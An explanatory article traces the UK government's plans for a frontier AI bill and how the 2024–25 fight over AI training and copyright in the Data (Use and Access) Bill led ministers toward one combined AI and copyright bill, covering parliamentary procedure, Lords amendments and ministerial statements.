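# The UK's plan to combine frontier AI rules and copyright in one AI bill

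## What was the original frontier AI bill, and how does a UK bill reach Parliament?

The UK's Labour government promised an AI bill in 2024 but had not published it by early December 2026. Ministers first planned a short bill (the narrow bill) for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers would widen it into a "comprehensive" bill (the combined bill) that would also settle how AI developers may use copyrighted work. Frontier safety rules deal with what a finished model can do, while copyright rules deal with the material used to train it. Part of the reason for putting both in one bill is how Parliament handles legislation.

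### What ministers planned in 2024

The narrow bill started from a non-binding agreement that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in November 2023, at an AI safety summit hosted by the then Conservative government at Bletchley Park. They agreed to let partner governments test their models for risks before release. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was responsible for the UK's testing. The Conservatives had concluded in a 2023 white paper that AI needed no law of its own. But Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) mentions rumours that, just before the 2024 election, they too were working on a bill to make the voluntary commitments mandatory.

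Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in the *Kickstart economic growth* chapter of its manifesto. The pledge takes up half a sentence, with the other half promising a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, and it comes straight after a plan to help regulators approve new technologies faster. It gave readers no reason to expect a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act.

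Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had been more specific in opposition. According to Deniston, Edwards and Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, in February 2024 he proposed a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data with the government, tell it whether they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests with independent oversight. By June his proposal was more modest. Harbottle & Lewis's *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* reports that he told London Tech Week Labour would require frontier labs to release their safety data, in order to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". Ministers never published a draft, so it is hard to tell whether the duty to notify the government survived into the later plans.

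The King's Speech took place on 17 July 2024, less than two weeks after the election. The government writes this speech, which lists the bills ministers intend to bring, and the monarch reads it out to open a session of Parliament. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers pledged to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The published text gives the name of a bill in square brackets after most legislative pledges, but not after the AI pledge. The list of bills in the accompanying briefing notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), doesn't include an AI bill either.

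This surprised people, since the press had trailed one. It was hardly a thin programme: the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* gives a count of 40 bills, the second highest since 1997. Deniston and colleagues supposed that a very new government hadn't yet worked out the detail. Horten (2024), in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, suggested the same and added that an AI bill might overlap with others in preparation, among them the bills on smart data and on cybersecurity. Both were guesses from outside government, though reasonable ones. (The smart data bill turned into the Data (Use and Access) Bill, where the fight over copyright later broke out.)

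In a statement that UK Parliament published after the speech, ministers called their proposals "highly targeted" and said the law would give AISI a permanent remit. Kyle gave the fullest public account at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces the newspaper's report. By then the bill had two functions.

One was to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding on the leading developers. Kyle described the existing arrangement as "working, it's a good code", so the case for legislating was about what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records a Lords debate later that month in which a minister said the law would build on the commitments from Bletchley and from the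 follow-up summit in Seoul.

The bill's other function was to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. In 2024 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until the government abolished it in 2026. AISI's staff worked for the same minister who was courting AI companies for investment. An arm's-length body has its own leadership and takes its day-to-day decisions without ministers, though a department still sponsors it. Kyle said the change would give AISI "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Ministers also spoke of a "statutory footing", which is slightly different. It means that an Act of Parliament establishes the body and sets out its remit, so a later minister would normally need Parliament's approval to abolish it.

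None of this clearly made AISI a regulator. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government's stated aim for the statutory footing is to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* collaboration with developers, which is somewhat at odds with a plan to make testing compulsory. Without a draft, nobody outside government could say which models would count as frontier, or what would happen to a company that refused a test.

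Kyle had meanwhile assured technology firms that the law would not become a sprawling "Christmas tree bill", according to Computing, a trade publication. The phrase is Westminster slang for a bill to which MPs, peers and other departments add their own unrelated measures until its original purpose is hard to see. TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models* traces the account of the bill's contents to the Financial Times, whose reporters had it from people briefed on the discussions. Kyle probably gave the assurance at a meeting at the end of July 2024, which Horten describes, also from the Financial Times. He discussed a prospective bill there with Google, Microsoft and Apple, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was present. The assurance is second-hand, but it matches what Kyle said in public in November closely enough that there is little reason to doubt it.

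The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* listed the same two functions for the bill, based on media reports. It also warned that there was no consensus about which risks were most pressing or how best to evaluate future systems. Even a short bill could be difficult to get right, because the value of a legal duty to submit to testing depends on the quality of the tests.

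### How a government bill gets its place

A parliament lasts from one general election to the next and is divided into sessions, which usually last about a year and begin with a King's Speech. The first session after an election tends to run longer. The one that opened in July 2024 lasted almost two years, as the Institute for Government's *King's Speech* explains, so there was no speech in 2025 and the next was on 13 May 2026.

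The distinction caused some confusion over the AI bill, and a reader in November 2024 could have found three different deadlines for it. The Financial Times reported Kyle as saying that MPs would get the bill in the current *parliament*, which could mean any time up to the next election, but the first line of its report said legislation would come "in the next year". Tech Monitor, covering the same remarks, said the bill would come in the current parliamentary *session*, which would have meant by spring 2026.

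Government departments have to bid for a place in a session's legislative programme. The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for officials, describes the procedure. Departments send their bids to the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, a Cabinet committee chaired by the Leader of the House of Commons, which usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots. Time in the Commons chamber is limited, and government legislation tends to get no more than a third of it, often less.

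The manual gives an example timetable. Nine to ten months before a session starts, the committee invites bids, the Cabinet takes a provisional view of the programme, and successful departments get provisional authority to start drafting. Five to six months before, the committee checks progress and considers any new bids. About a month before, the Cabinet settles the programme and the text of the King's Speech. For a session starting in May 2026, the bidding round would fall in roughly July or August 2025.

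A department that misses the round can still bid later, since urgent needs can arise at any time and ministers can introduce bills that were not in the speech. But a late bid has to be strong, because another department's bill may have to make way for it. Ministers are not supposed to promise a bill in the coming session until the committee has agreed to it. Before then, the approved wording is that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". This convention may help explain why the AI line in July 2024 committed the government to a direction but not to a particular session.

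The narrow bill would have had a mixed score on the committee's criteria. It was a manifesto commitment, which counts in its favour. But the committee also considers whether ministers could get the same result without primary legislation, and the technology secretary was saying that the voluntary code worked. Other criteria include how far the policy has advanced, whether the department has published a draft, and what difficulties to expect from Parliament and interested groups.

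A bill's readiness depends on consultation. Before drafting starts, a department normally publishes a discussion document (a green paper), then firmer proposals (a white paper), and consults the public at least once. The relevant Cabinet committee must agree the policy before the department can instruct Parliamentary Counsel, the lawyers who write government bills. A politically important bill can win a slot with details still missing, provided the committee is confident that the department can settle them in time, allowing for consultation where appropriate. For the narrow bill, the government said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's summary of its reply to the committee. Ministers then postponed the bill more than once.

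Bills that two departments share take more work. One department leads, but ministers in both should make strategic decisions in parallel, and officials have to agree early who is responsible for which clauses. The UK government warns departments in the manual that a bill that falls badly behind can drop out of the programme.

### Why scope matters, especially in the Lords

Once a bill is in Parliament, MPs and peers can try to add to it by amendment, but the amendment must be within the bill's scope. UK Parliament's *Scope and amendments*, which advises MPs, defines scope as "what the bill is about", and the existing clauses and schedules determine this. An MP can bring in a new topic only if it is reasonably close to what is already in the bill.

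Every bill also has a long title, which states its purposes at the top. Drafters word it carefully, and it is a useful guide to the bill's scope, but it doesn't determine that scope alone. Under a standing order published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee may make any amendment relevant to the bill's subject matter. If the amendment falls outside the long title, the committee changes the title to fit.

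Governments can draft a bill narrowly to keep out amendments they don't want. In October 2019, Boris Johnson's government wanted an early general election and wrote a bill that did little except move the date. Opponents wanted to add a second Brexit referendum or give several million more people the vote. According to the New Statesman (2019), the government had kept the bill narrow on purpose, and it was very hard to see how any Speaker could rule such amendments in scope.

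In the Commons, a government with a large majority, as Labour had after July 2024, can usually vote down unwelcome amendments. The chair can also decline to select them for debate, and a programme motion limits the time for each stage. In the Lords, no party has a majority. According to the Institute for Government's *How are bills amended by parliament?*, nobody selects amendments there, so peers can debate every one that a member has published, and no programme motions limit the time. The clerks advise on whether an amendment is within the bill's scope, but the House itself decides.

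If peers pass an amendment against the government's wishes, MPs can remove it, and peers can then put it back or propose a different version. The bill goes back and forth between the Houses until both agree on the same text, a stage called ping-pong. The government usually prevails, but only after a delay and often after making concessions.

This is the practical reason to avoid a Christmas tree bill. If the bill had covered only model testing and AISI, peers could have proposed few amendments within its scope. An amendment on police use of facial recognition, for example, would have been well outside it. Copyright is less clear-cut, because a peer could argue that a duty to disclose training material belongs in a bill that already makes the same companies disclose safety data about the same models. A narrow bill would therefore have lowered the risk of a copyright fight without removing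 it. If the bill had covered AI in general, ministers could hardly have argued that such amendments were out of scope.

### Copyright and the training of AI models

To train a model, a developer first collects and stores a very large amount of text, images, sound or video, much of it from the open web. Software then breaks the material into small pieces and turns them into numbers. For a language model, the training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal values to improve its predictions, repeating this an enormous number of times. The result is a set of numerical values rather than a library of the originals, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from them. The legal difficulty starts when the developer stores the material, because under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 storing a work electronically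 counts as copying it, and copying needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

In 2024 the exception closest to covering AI training was section 29A of that Act, on text and data mining. It lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it so that a computer can analyse it, but only for non-commercial research. A publisher can't remove this right by contract, but the researcher needs the copyright owner's authorisation to pass the copy on or use it for another purpose. A university team studying language could therefore rely on section 29A, while a company training a commercial chatbot needed a licence or another exception for copies made in the UK. UK law mostly did not apply to copies made abroad, which is one reason both sides found the position unsatisfactory.

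Creators object to unlicensed training largely because of money. Horten writes that copyright underpins how authors and publishers get paid. By the time of her article, publishers had begun to sue AI companies, and the parenting site Mumsnet was suing OpenAI. She also notes that copyright was a last-minute addition to the EU's AI Act, so the UK would not be the first to add copyright to a law about something else. In 2022 the Conservative government proposed extending the mining exception to commercial use, but it dropped the plan in 2023 after the creative industries protested. In November 2024 Taylor Wessing was again discussing a commercial exception, in the same briefing as the promised frontier law, and the government opened a consultation on one the following month.

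## How did a data bill become a fight over AI and copyright?

The government consulted on AI and copyright from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, while it was taking a separate data bill through Parliament. Peers who distrusted its copyright plans used the data bill to demand an alternative. The narrow frontier AI bill played almost no part in this. The consultation document, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), mentions it in one sentence, as something the government had "also committed" to, before returning to training data.

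### What ministers proposed

Ministers wanted copyright owners to control their work and have a way to get paid for it, AI developers to have wide access to good material, and developers to be more open about what they used. They set out four options, numbered 0 to 3.

Option 0 was to leave the law alone, which ministers thought would prolong the uncertainty for both industries. Option 1 was to require a licence in every case. CMS's *Copyright and AI* explains that this would have applied to companies selling AI services in the UK even if they trained their models abroad, and that ministers feared it would make the country less attractive to developers. Option 2 was a broad exception for data mining, similar to Singapore's. It would have suited developers, but A&O Shearman's *AI and copyright* points out that copyright owners could not have controlled the use of their works or asked for payment.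 Ministers preferred option 3, an exception that copyright owners could opt out of, combined with transparency measures.

The opt-out exception resembled an existing EU rule. Developers would no longer have needed permission to copy a novel for commercial training unless its owner had reserved the rights. Owners who had never heard of the scheme, and so had not reserved their rights, would have lost control over this use of their work.

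For that to be fair, owners needed a practical way to opt out, and they didn't have one. The government conceded in the consultation that the available tools had "significant technical limitations" and lacked common standards and wide adoption. The best-known is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to keep out of some or all of the site. Crawlers can ignore the request, and in a Commons debate in May 2025, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces, one MP said that AI companies were doing so. Robots.txt also covers websites rather than individual works, so a photographer can't use it to protect a picture that other people have posted elsewhere.

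Ministers said they weren't proposing to bring in the exception at once, and that the new rules could take effect once copyright owners of all sizes had effective and accessible tools. The safeguard therefore depended on technology that nobody had yet got to work at scale. By announcing a preference before that technology was ready, ministers convinced many creators that the government had already picked a side.

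Ministers also gave conflicting accounts of the existing law. In the foreword to the consultation, they called its application to AI training "disputed". On 22 May 2025, Kyle told MPs that the law was "very certain" but not fit for purpose. Chris Bryant, a junior minister in his department, said on 3 June that everybody agreed it was clear. The next day, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who was handling the data bill in the Lords, told peers that the law was "complex and disputed", as Westminster Brief records.

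Campaigners in the Lords went on to argue that, if the law was already clear, copyright owners needed a way to find out who was breaking it more than they needed a new exception.

### How copyright got into the bill

The data bill entered the Lords in October 2024. It was the third attempt at broadly the same bill, after the second fell at the 2024 election. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), its main provisions included digital identity services, "smart data" schemes, which extend the idea behind open banking to other industries, and changes to data protection law and the regulator that enforces it. As introduced, the bill did not deal with AI training.

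Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who sits as a crossbencher (a peer with no party), brought copyright into the data bill. She had already tried to amend a digital competition bill in January 2024, when Jones's party, Labour, was in opposition. Jones had hoped that the competition bill would deliver "long-overdue copyright protection", as Kidron reminded her in the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, but by 2025 Jones was the minister opposing Kidron.

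On 28 January 2025 peers passed Kidron's first package by 145 votes to 126. According to The Independent's *Government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI data scraping*, the package would have made AI companies explicitly subject to UK copyright law, improved transparency and given copyright owners a procedure for redress. It would have required companies to disclose their crawlers and training material. The formal vote, recorded in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), was on a minor part of the package, which would have required the data protection regulator to assess in its reports how well it was carrying out its new enforcement duties.

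The government removed these clauses in a Commons committee in March, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. On 7 May the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore the requirement that AI developers and crawler operators comply with copyright law. She lost by 88 votes to 287, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025), though TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) lists 286 noes.

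Ministers then offered clauses of their own, which required them to publish an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development within twelve months of the bill becoming law. Also on 7 May, Bryant moved an amendment adding provision about "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems" to the bill's long title. MPs agreed to it without a vote, as TheyWorkForYou shows.

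This undercut what became the government's standard argument. A week later Bryant told MPs that the bill "was never intended to deal with copyright and artificial intelligence at all", which was a fair description of its origins. On 22 May Kyle went further, saying that the bill "does not mention AI or copyright" and "has nothing to do with those items". That was wrong, because the title now mentioned both, and the amendment MPs were debating that afternoon set its deadline by reference to the bill's own clause on copyright and AI. He would have been right to say only that the bill left copyright law unchanged, which Kidron accepted.

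Changing the title also made it harder to argue that copyright fell outside the bill's scope, though peers had passed the January package before the change. Kidron said in June the parliamentary clerks had no problem with her amendments.

### Three more amendments

The bill returned to the Lords on 12 May, and ping-pong began. Kidron offered amendment 49B, which UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* prints in full. It would have given ministers twelve months to lay draft regulations covering anyone who offered an AI model to a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. Those companies would have had to publish information about the material used at every stage, from the first round of training to retrieval, in which a finished model looks up documents to help answer a question. They would also have had to give copyright owners a way to identify each of their works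 in that material, and to name every crawler they used, along with its purpose and the company responsible for it.

Amendment 49B made enforcement compulsory. Kidron borrowed its enforcement provisions, including financial penalties, from the part of the bill on smart data. Peers passed the amendment by 272 votes to 125. According to UK Parliament, 156 Conservatives and 53 Liberal Democrats voted for it, but only seven Labour peers did.

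MPs rejected the Lords amendment on 14 May by 297 votes to 168, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). Their only formal reason was that it "would involve charges on public funds". Under a rule called financial privilege, the Commons claims the final say over tax and public spending, so the chair announces when a Lords amendment would affect either. MPs can still accept such an amendment, and the chair then has the House's waiver of its privilege entered in the official Journal. If they reject it, they cite only the cost, and by convention peers don't send back the same demand.

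Kidron therefore wrote a shorter version, 49D. It dropped the separate rules on crawlers and required developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works the developers had used and how they had obtained them. Ministers could finish their own report first and would then have six months to lay draft regulations. Enforcement became optional, probably to avoid a second ruling on cost. Peers passed 49D on 19 May by 289 votes to 118, the largest majority of the dispute according to UK Parliament's records.

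The chair still ruled that the amendment engaged financial privilege. MPs rejected it on 22 May by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote. Some opposition MPs found the ruling baffling, and a Conservative frontbencher in the Lords later accused the government of hiding behind process. The deputy speaker said the ruling was a matter for the chair, not ministers. But ministers could have asked MPs to waive the privilege, and the ruling meant ministers did not have to give a formal reason that addressed the amendment's substance.

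They did argue about the substance at length in the chamber. Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of a one-hour debate on 22 May. He began by regretting that the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that by indicating a preferred option he had appeared to take a side before everyone felt listened to. He said he had believed that an opt-out might bring the two sides together, but now accepted that it would not. He came close to abandoning option 3 but didn't quite say so, although a Labour MP had asked him to do so once and for all. He also promised working groups with members from both industries.

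He was less careful about 49D itself, telling MPs that it contained no enforcement powers and suggesting that he might not use its powers at all. In fact, under its wording ministers "must" make the regulations and "may" include enforcement. Some of its supporters also misread it, arguing that it couldn't cost anything because it only used the word "may". The complaint about enforcement was also somewhat unfair, since MPs had rejected a version with compulsory enforcement eight days earlier because of its cost.

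After failing twice to get regulations, Kidron asked for a draft bill, a much weaker demand because a draft bill binds nobody. Amendment 49F would have given ministers three months from the publication of their report to make a statement on the scale and effects of copyright infringement by AI companies. On the same day, they would have had to publish a draft bill requiring developers to disclose which works they had used, how they had accessed them and which third parties had supplied them. The draft would have had to provide for enforcement, and committees in both Houses would have examined it.

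Peers passed Amendment 49F on 2 June by 242 votes to 116, according to UK Parliament, and MPs rejected it the next day by 317 votes to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). In giving their reason, MPs began by calling the proposed statement "unnecessary", because ministers had already agreed to cover the same issues in their report and impact assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). MPs didn't rely on cost this time.

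In the debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, Bryant objected to the draft bill mainly on constitutional grounds. He argued that one session of Parliament can't bind the next, and said he knew of no earlier bill that had dictated the contents of a future one. He also asked who would decide whether the draft's provisions on enforcement were good enough. He added that a draft would slow things down, because a real bill would still have to follow. This last point has some force, but it was weaker because he couldn't say when the real bill was coming.

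Until then, peers had replaced each rejected amendment with a new one. On 4 June they had to decide whether to insist on 49F. If they did, and MPs then insisted on rejecting it without offering an alternative, the whole bill would fall under the rule of double insistence. Jones warned that peers were risking the loss of new offences on intimate deepfakes and a measure to help bereaved parents get their children's data. Kidron, who had campaigned for the data measure herself, resented the suggestion. She replied that only the Commons could now kill the bill, and she promised to accept whatever MPs did next.

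Peers insisted by 221 votes to 116, as UK Parliament records, but support was slipping. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, voted with the government on this issue for the first time. He thought ministers had handled it "appallingly", but that the bill was too important to lose and it was time to listen to the elected House. Kidron's promise, which Bryant read back to MPs on 10 June, had also removed much of the threat.

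### One part of the law, or all of it

By this stage both sides said developers should disclose what they train on, but they disagreed about whether Parliament could legislate for that before it had settled everything else.

Bryant wanted to deal with the subject "in the round rather than piecemeal" (Parallel Parliament, *Consideration of Lords message*, 2025), a phrase he repeated with small variations for the next month. He argued that a duty to disclose would achieve nothing unless Parliament also decided what happened to a company that refused. A prominent figure in music had explained to him in detail what transparency would require in that industry, and had said that publishing would be completely different. Nobody had yet debated whether works made by AI should have copyright. Officials were still reading the 11,500 responses to the consultation, and Jones asked what she was supposed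 to tell the respondents if Parliament fixed the answer first.

Critics replied that a later law would come too late for creative workers, because companies were already copying their material. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, made this point to Kyle on 22 May. She also said that the previous government had tried a working group of AI companies and creative industries, but the AI companies had walked away from it. Kyle said that the Conservatives had cancelled it. When an MP asked Bryant for a timetable, he said only "as soon as possible". Another MP predicted that the ministers would be promoted before any such bill appeared.

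Kidron also complained that the government's objections kept changing. By her account, it had rejected her first scheme as too comprehensive and the next as too soon, then complained that what was left was not comprehensive enough. Jones and Bryant might have answered that they had wanted a full consultation all along, but they never proposed a transparency clause of their own, even one that would take effect later.

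The critics' best suggestion was a backstop power, which would let ministers make rules on transparency later if they needed to. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, compared it to the "Napster clause" in the Digital Economy Act 2010, named after the file-sharing service. She said the government had taken that power in case illegal downloading badly damaged the music industry. Kyle objected that his successors might use such a power very differently. Bryant objected that Parliament can't amend regulations, only accept or reject them. He also told MPs that the 2010 Act had followed a white paper and that most of it had never come into force.

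These are respectable reasons for preferring an Act, but they don't show that a reserve power would have done any harm. Kidron's amendments required both Houses to approve the regulations, and ministers could have replaced the power with a full law whenever they had one ready. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked on 11 June why the government wouldn't take a power it was free not to use. Jones answered that the government's existing powers were enough to make the regulations once it had finished its work. She didn't say which powers, and her answer is hard to reconcile with Kyle's insistence that the problem needed comprehensive legislation.

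The government was right, though, that none of the amendments would have stopped any copying in the summer of 2025, a point its opponents tended to skip. Ministers could have taken until June 2026 just to lay draft regulations under 49B, or until December 2026 under 49D if the report had taken its full twelve months. The amendments did offer creators a deadline, which the government was refusing to set.

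### The settlement of 11 June

On 10 June MPs voted 303 to 189, by TheyWorkForYou's count, to stand by their rejection of 49F. This time the chair announced that financial privilege did not arise. The bill survived because MPs offered other amendments in place of 49F. Peers accepted those amendments the next day, and the bill received Royal Assent on 19 June (Vaz, 2025), becoming the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the Data Act).

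The Act does not require AI developers to disclose what they trained on. Its duties on this subject fall on the secretary of state. Section 135 requires an economic impact assessment of each of the four options in the consultation, including the effects on copyright owners and on AI developers and users. Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. According to Hogan Lovells, the report must cover systems developed outside the UK and include proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing, and enforcement, including by a regulator. Section 137 requires a progress statement to Parliament on both documents within six months of Royal Assent, unless they have already been published.

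The deadline for the two documents was one of the few things peers managed to change. It was twelve months when MPs sent the bill back to the Lords in May. On 2 June Jones offered to cut it to nine, and also offered the progress statement and two extra topics for the report, enforcement and models trained abroad. Kidron said she had not heard of the offer before and that it was not a real change. The government tabled the concessions as amendments on 4 June, but peers insisted on 49F, so the Commons had to pass the concessions on 10 June instead. Peers finally accepted the nine-month deadline.

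The deadline for publishing the impact assessment and the report moved from 18 June 2026 to 18 March 2026, with the progress statement due by 18 December 2025. After weeks of argument, Collins was unimpressed by the change, which she described to the Commons as "just three months". Neither the assessment nor the report would oblige ministers to legislate, but Jones told peers on 11 June that she expected any comprehensive AI law to address AI's implications for the creative sector.

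## What did ministers decide in June 2025, and why?

On 7 June 2025, with the two Houses still deadlocked over Kidron's request for a draft bill, the Guardian reported that the government had delayed AI regulation by at least a year and would introduce a bigger bill instead. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the story, Peter Kyle planned to introduce it in the next parliamentary session, to cover issues such as safety and copyright. The bill wouldn't be ready before the next King's Speech, which the Guardian's sources thought could come in May 2026.

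Ministers chose the AI bill to deal with copyright before they had a solution. An unnamed government source said, "We feel we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright." The source added that the government had been meeting creators and technology companies, that there were "interesting ideas", and that the work would "begin in earnest once the data bill passes".

### How firm was the plan?

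Tech Monitor wrote that the Guardian was quoting Kyle, but the only direct quotation in its account is from the unnamed source. By mid-July the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) was reporting that Kyle himself had said the bill would wait until the next session, but it may have been relying on the Guardian.

Kyle confirmed part of the story on Sunday 8 June, when he told Sky News that the government was "going to legislate for AI" and would balance this with "the same legislation that we'll bring in to modernise the copyright legislation", according to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row*, a Press Association report. This is the best evidence that the government intended a combined bill, since the responsible minister was speaking on the record about a single law. But it is one loosely worded sentence from a television interview, and he gave no date. Although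 he had just been talking about using AI safely, he didn't mention frontier models or compulsory testing.

He also told the BBC that day that he had "mistakenly" called the opt-out his preferred option and had "gone back to the drawing board". He thus withdrew the government's only copyright policy on the same weekend that he spoke of adding copyright to the AI bill.

Ministers may not have decided on a combined bill in June 2025. The bidding round for the next session had probably not begun by early June. Kyle could plan to bid for one, but there is no public sign that his colleagues had agreed to it.

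### What ministers told Parliament

Kyle was already using the word "comprehensive" more than two weeks before the Guardian's story. In the Commons debate of 22 May, which Westminster Brief reproduces, he said the country needed "a comprehensive set of legislative measures" rather than Kidron's amendment. He described a bill that would encourage AI companies to invest in the UK and give creators modern digital rights. The problems he mentioned for the AI sector were obstacles to investment, and he didn't mention frontier safety or AISI. When a Labour MP asked him about "the promised AI and IP [intellectual property] Bill", he didn't object to the name, but replied that the legislative programme was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House.

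The minister's remarks sounded like a promise of a copyright law. Hersey (2025) reported them that way the next morning in *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says*, for the regulatory news service MLex.

On 10 June, three days after the Guardian's story, Chris Bryant told MPs that a proper compromise would need "all the bits of the jigsaw", and that transparency was only one of them. The others he discussed, such as technical tools, licensing and access to data, were also part of the copyright dispute. He didn't mention frontier safety. Westminster Brief records that when the Conservative MP Julian Smith said he hoped Bryant would confirm a timeline and a legislative vehicle, Bryant answered, "I am not going to do that".

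Bryant began that speech by correcting the Guardian, which over the weekend had called the data bill "the AI Bill" and said it would let technology companies use copyrighted material. He told MPs that both statements were wrong, but he did not dispute the newspaper's report of a combined bill. His silence is only weak evidence that the report was accurate, though he could easily have denied it while correcting the other claims.

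Baroness Jones came closer than either of them to connecting the two subjects in Parliament. In June she told peers that the government was "looking at the case for more comprehensive AI legislation" that would deliver its manifesto commitment, and that she expected any such law to cover the creative sector. Pinsent Masons, the law firm that quotes her, adds in brackets that the commitment was to grow the creative industries, but she more likely meant the pledge to regulate the most powerful models. On 2 July Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, also promised "AI legislation which delivers on our manifesto commitment", in a written answer about defamation by AI models published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If Jones meant that pledge, she did put frontier rules and copyright in the same prospective law. But the government had not decided to introduce one,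 and on 11 June she told peers she was not "pre-judging any future legislation".

The link between copyright and frontier safety therefore rests mostly on the Guardian's report, with some support from Kyle's interview and from Jones.

Later official statements were even vaguer. On 25 June an MP asked when ministers would introduce proposals on AI, and Bryant replied that they would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark promised a public consultation later in the year on "wider legislative proposals", and repeated the promise on 7 July in an answer that Parallel Parliament also published.

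That summer Lord Vallance, the science minister, told peers that officials were preparing this consultation for "a more widespread AI Bill", which would help the UK deal with AI security risks. This was almost the reverse of Kyle's speech in May, because Vallance included security and didn't mention copyright. He told Kidron about a planned "creative content exchange", which would pool material from the creative industries so that AI companies could license it more easily, but as a programme separate from the bill. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, meanwhile promised MPs a statement by the end of the year on "the future of the copyright framework". Westminster Brief reported all three statements.

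By November ministers wouldn't say what kind of law they had in mind. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government's talks on copyright would be meaningless without a bill the following year. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until the talks had finished, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. Hersey understood her to mean AI legislation in general, which would make any frontier law wait for the copyright talks. She may have meant only a copyright bill, since the question was about copyright.

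The government never published a draft of a combined bill or a consultation on one. In January 2026 Clement-Jones complained that peers had seen "neither the promised consultation nor any draft legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). That month, the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that a dedicated AI bill in 2026 "currently seems unlikely".

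### Why put both subjects in one bill?

No minister explained this in public. There are several plausible reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The obvious reason is that ministers needed to get the data bill through the Lords. Kyle had told MPs on 22 May, "let us just put this data Bill behind us". On 10 June Bryant said the EU was about to review whether UK law protected personal data well enough for data to keep flowing freely from Europe, and that renewing that arrangement depended on the UK having settled its law. The timing also fits. On Friday 6 June Kyle wrote to committee chairs to offer MPs and peers a working group on AI and copyright (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). The Guardian published its story on Saturday, Kyle gave his interviews on Sunday, and MPs voted on Tuesday. Caroline Dinenage told the Commons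 that ministers were trying "to placate peers".

Kyle more or less admitted that the working group was meant to reassure MPs and peers. In a second letter, on 19 June, he apologised to the chairs for failing to consult them "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers", according to Beyond the Vote. The combined bill may also have been meant as reassurance, but that is an inference. If it was, the convention against promising bills early would explain why Bryant still refused to confirm it at the despatch box. Kyle was able to float the idea through a newspaper briefing and a Sunday interview instead.

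The idea of covering AI and copyright in one bill also predated the fight in the Lords. According to Taylor Wessing, Clark said at Labour's conference in September 2024 that she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify how copyrighted material could be used. The firm took this as a hint that the AI law might cover more than frontier safety. So ministers probably didn't invent the combination in June just to end ping-pong, though the dispute may well have led them to revive it.

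Another possible reason is that Kyle had promised to act on both AI and copyright but could expect at most one slot for a bill. Westminster Brief records that when Bryant was asked on 3 June for a timetable on copyright, he said there were "plenty of other priorities for legislation". The Guardian's source called the AI bill a "vehicle", a government term for a bill that can carry someone else's policy. Nobody said outright that the aim was to save a slot. Combining the two would also have worked only if both halves were ready together, and the copyright half was still waiting for a workable way to reserve rights, which the testing rules did not need.

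Ministers were most open about wanting a bargain between the AI sector and the creative industries. Bryant told MPs that this would be "the single most important compromise" and that the two sides would have to negotiate it over the next few months. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, had also written to Kyle asking for time to find an answer that benefited both sectors. A wide bill makes such a bargain easier because each side can accept a clause it dislikes in return for one it wants.

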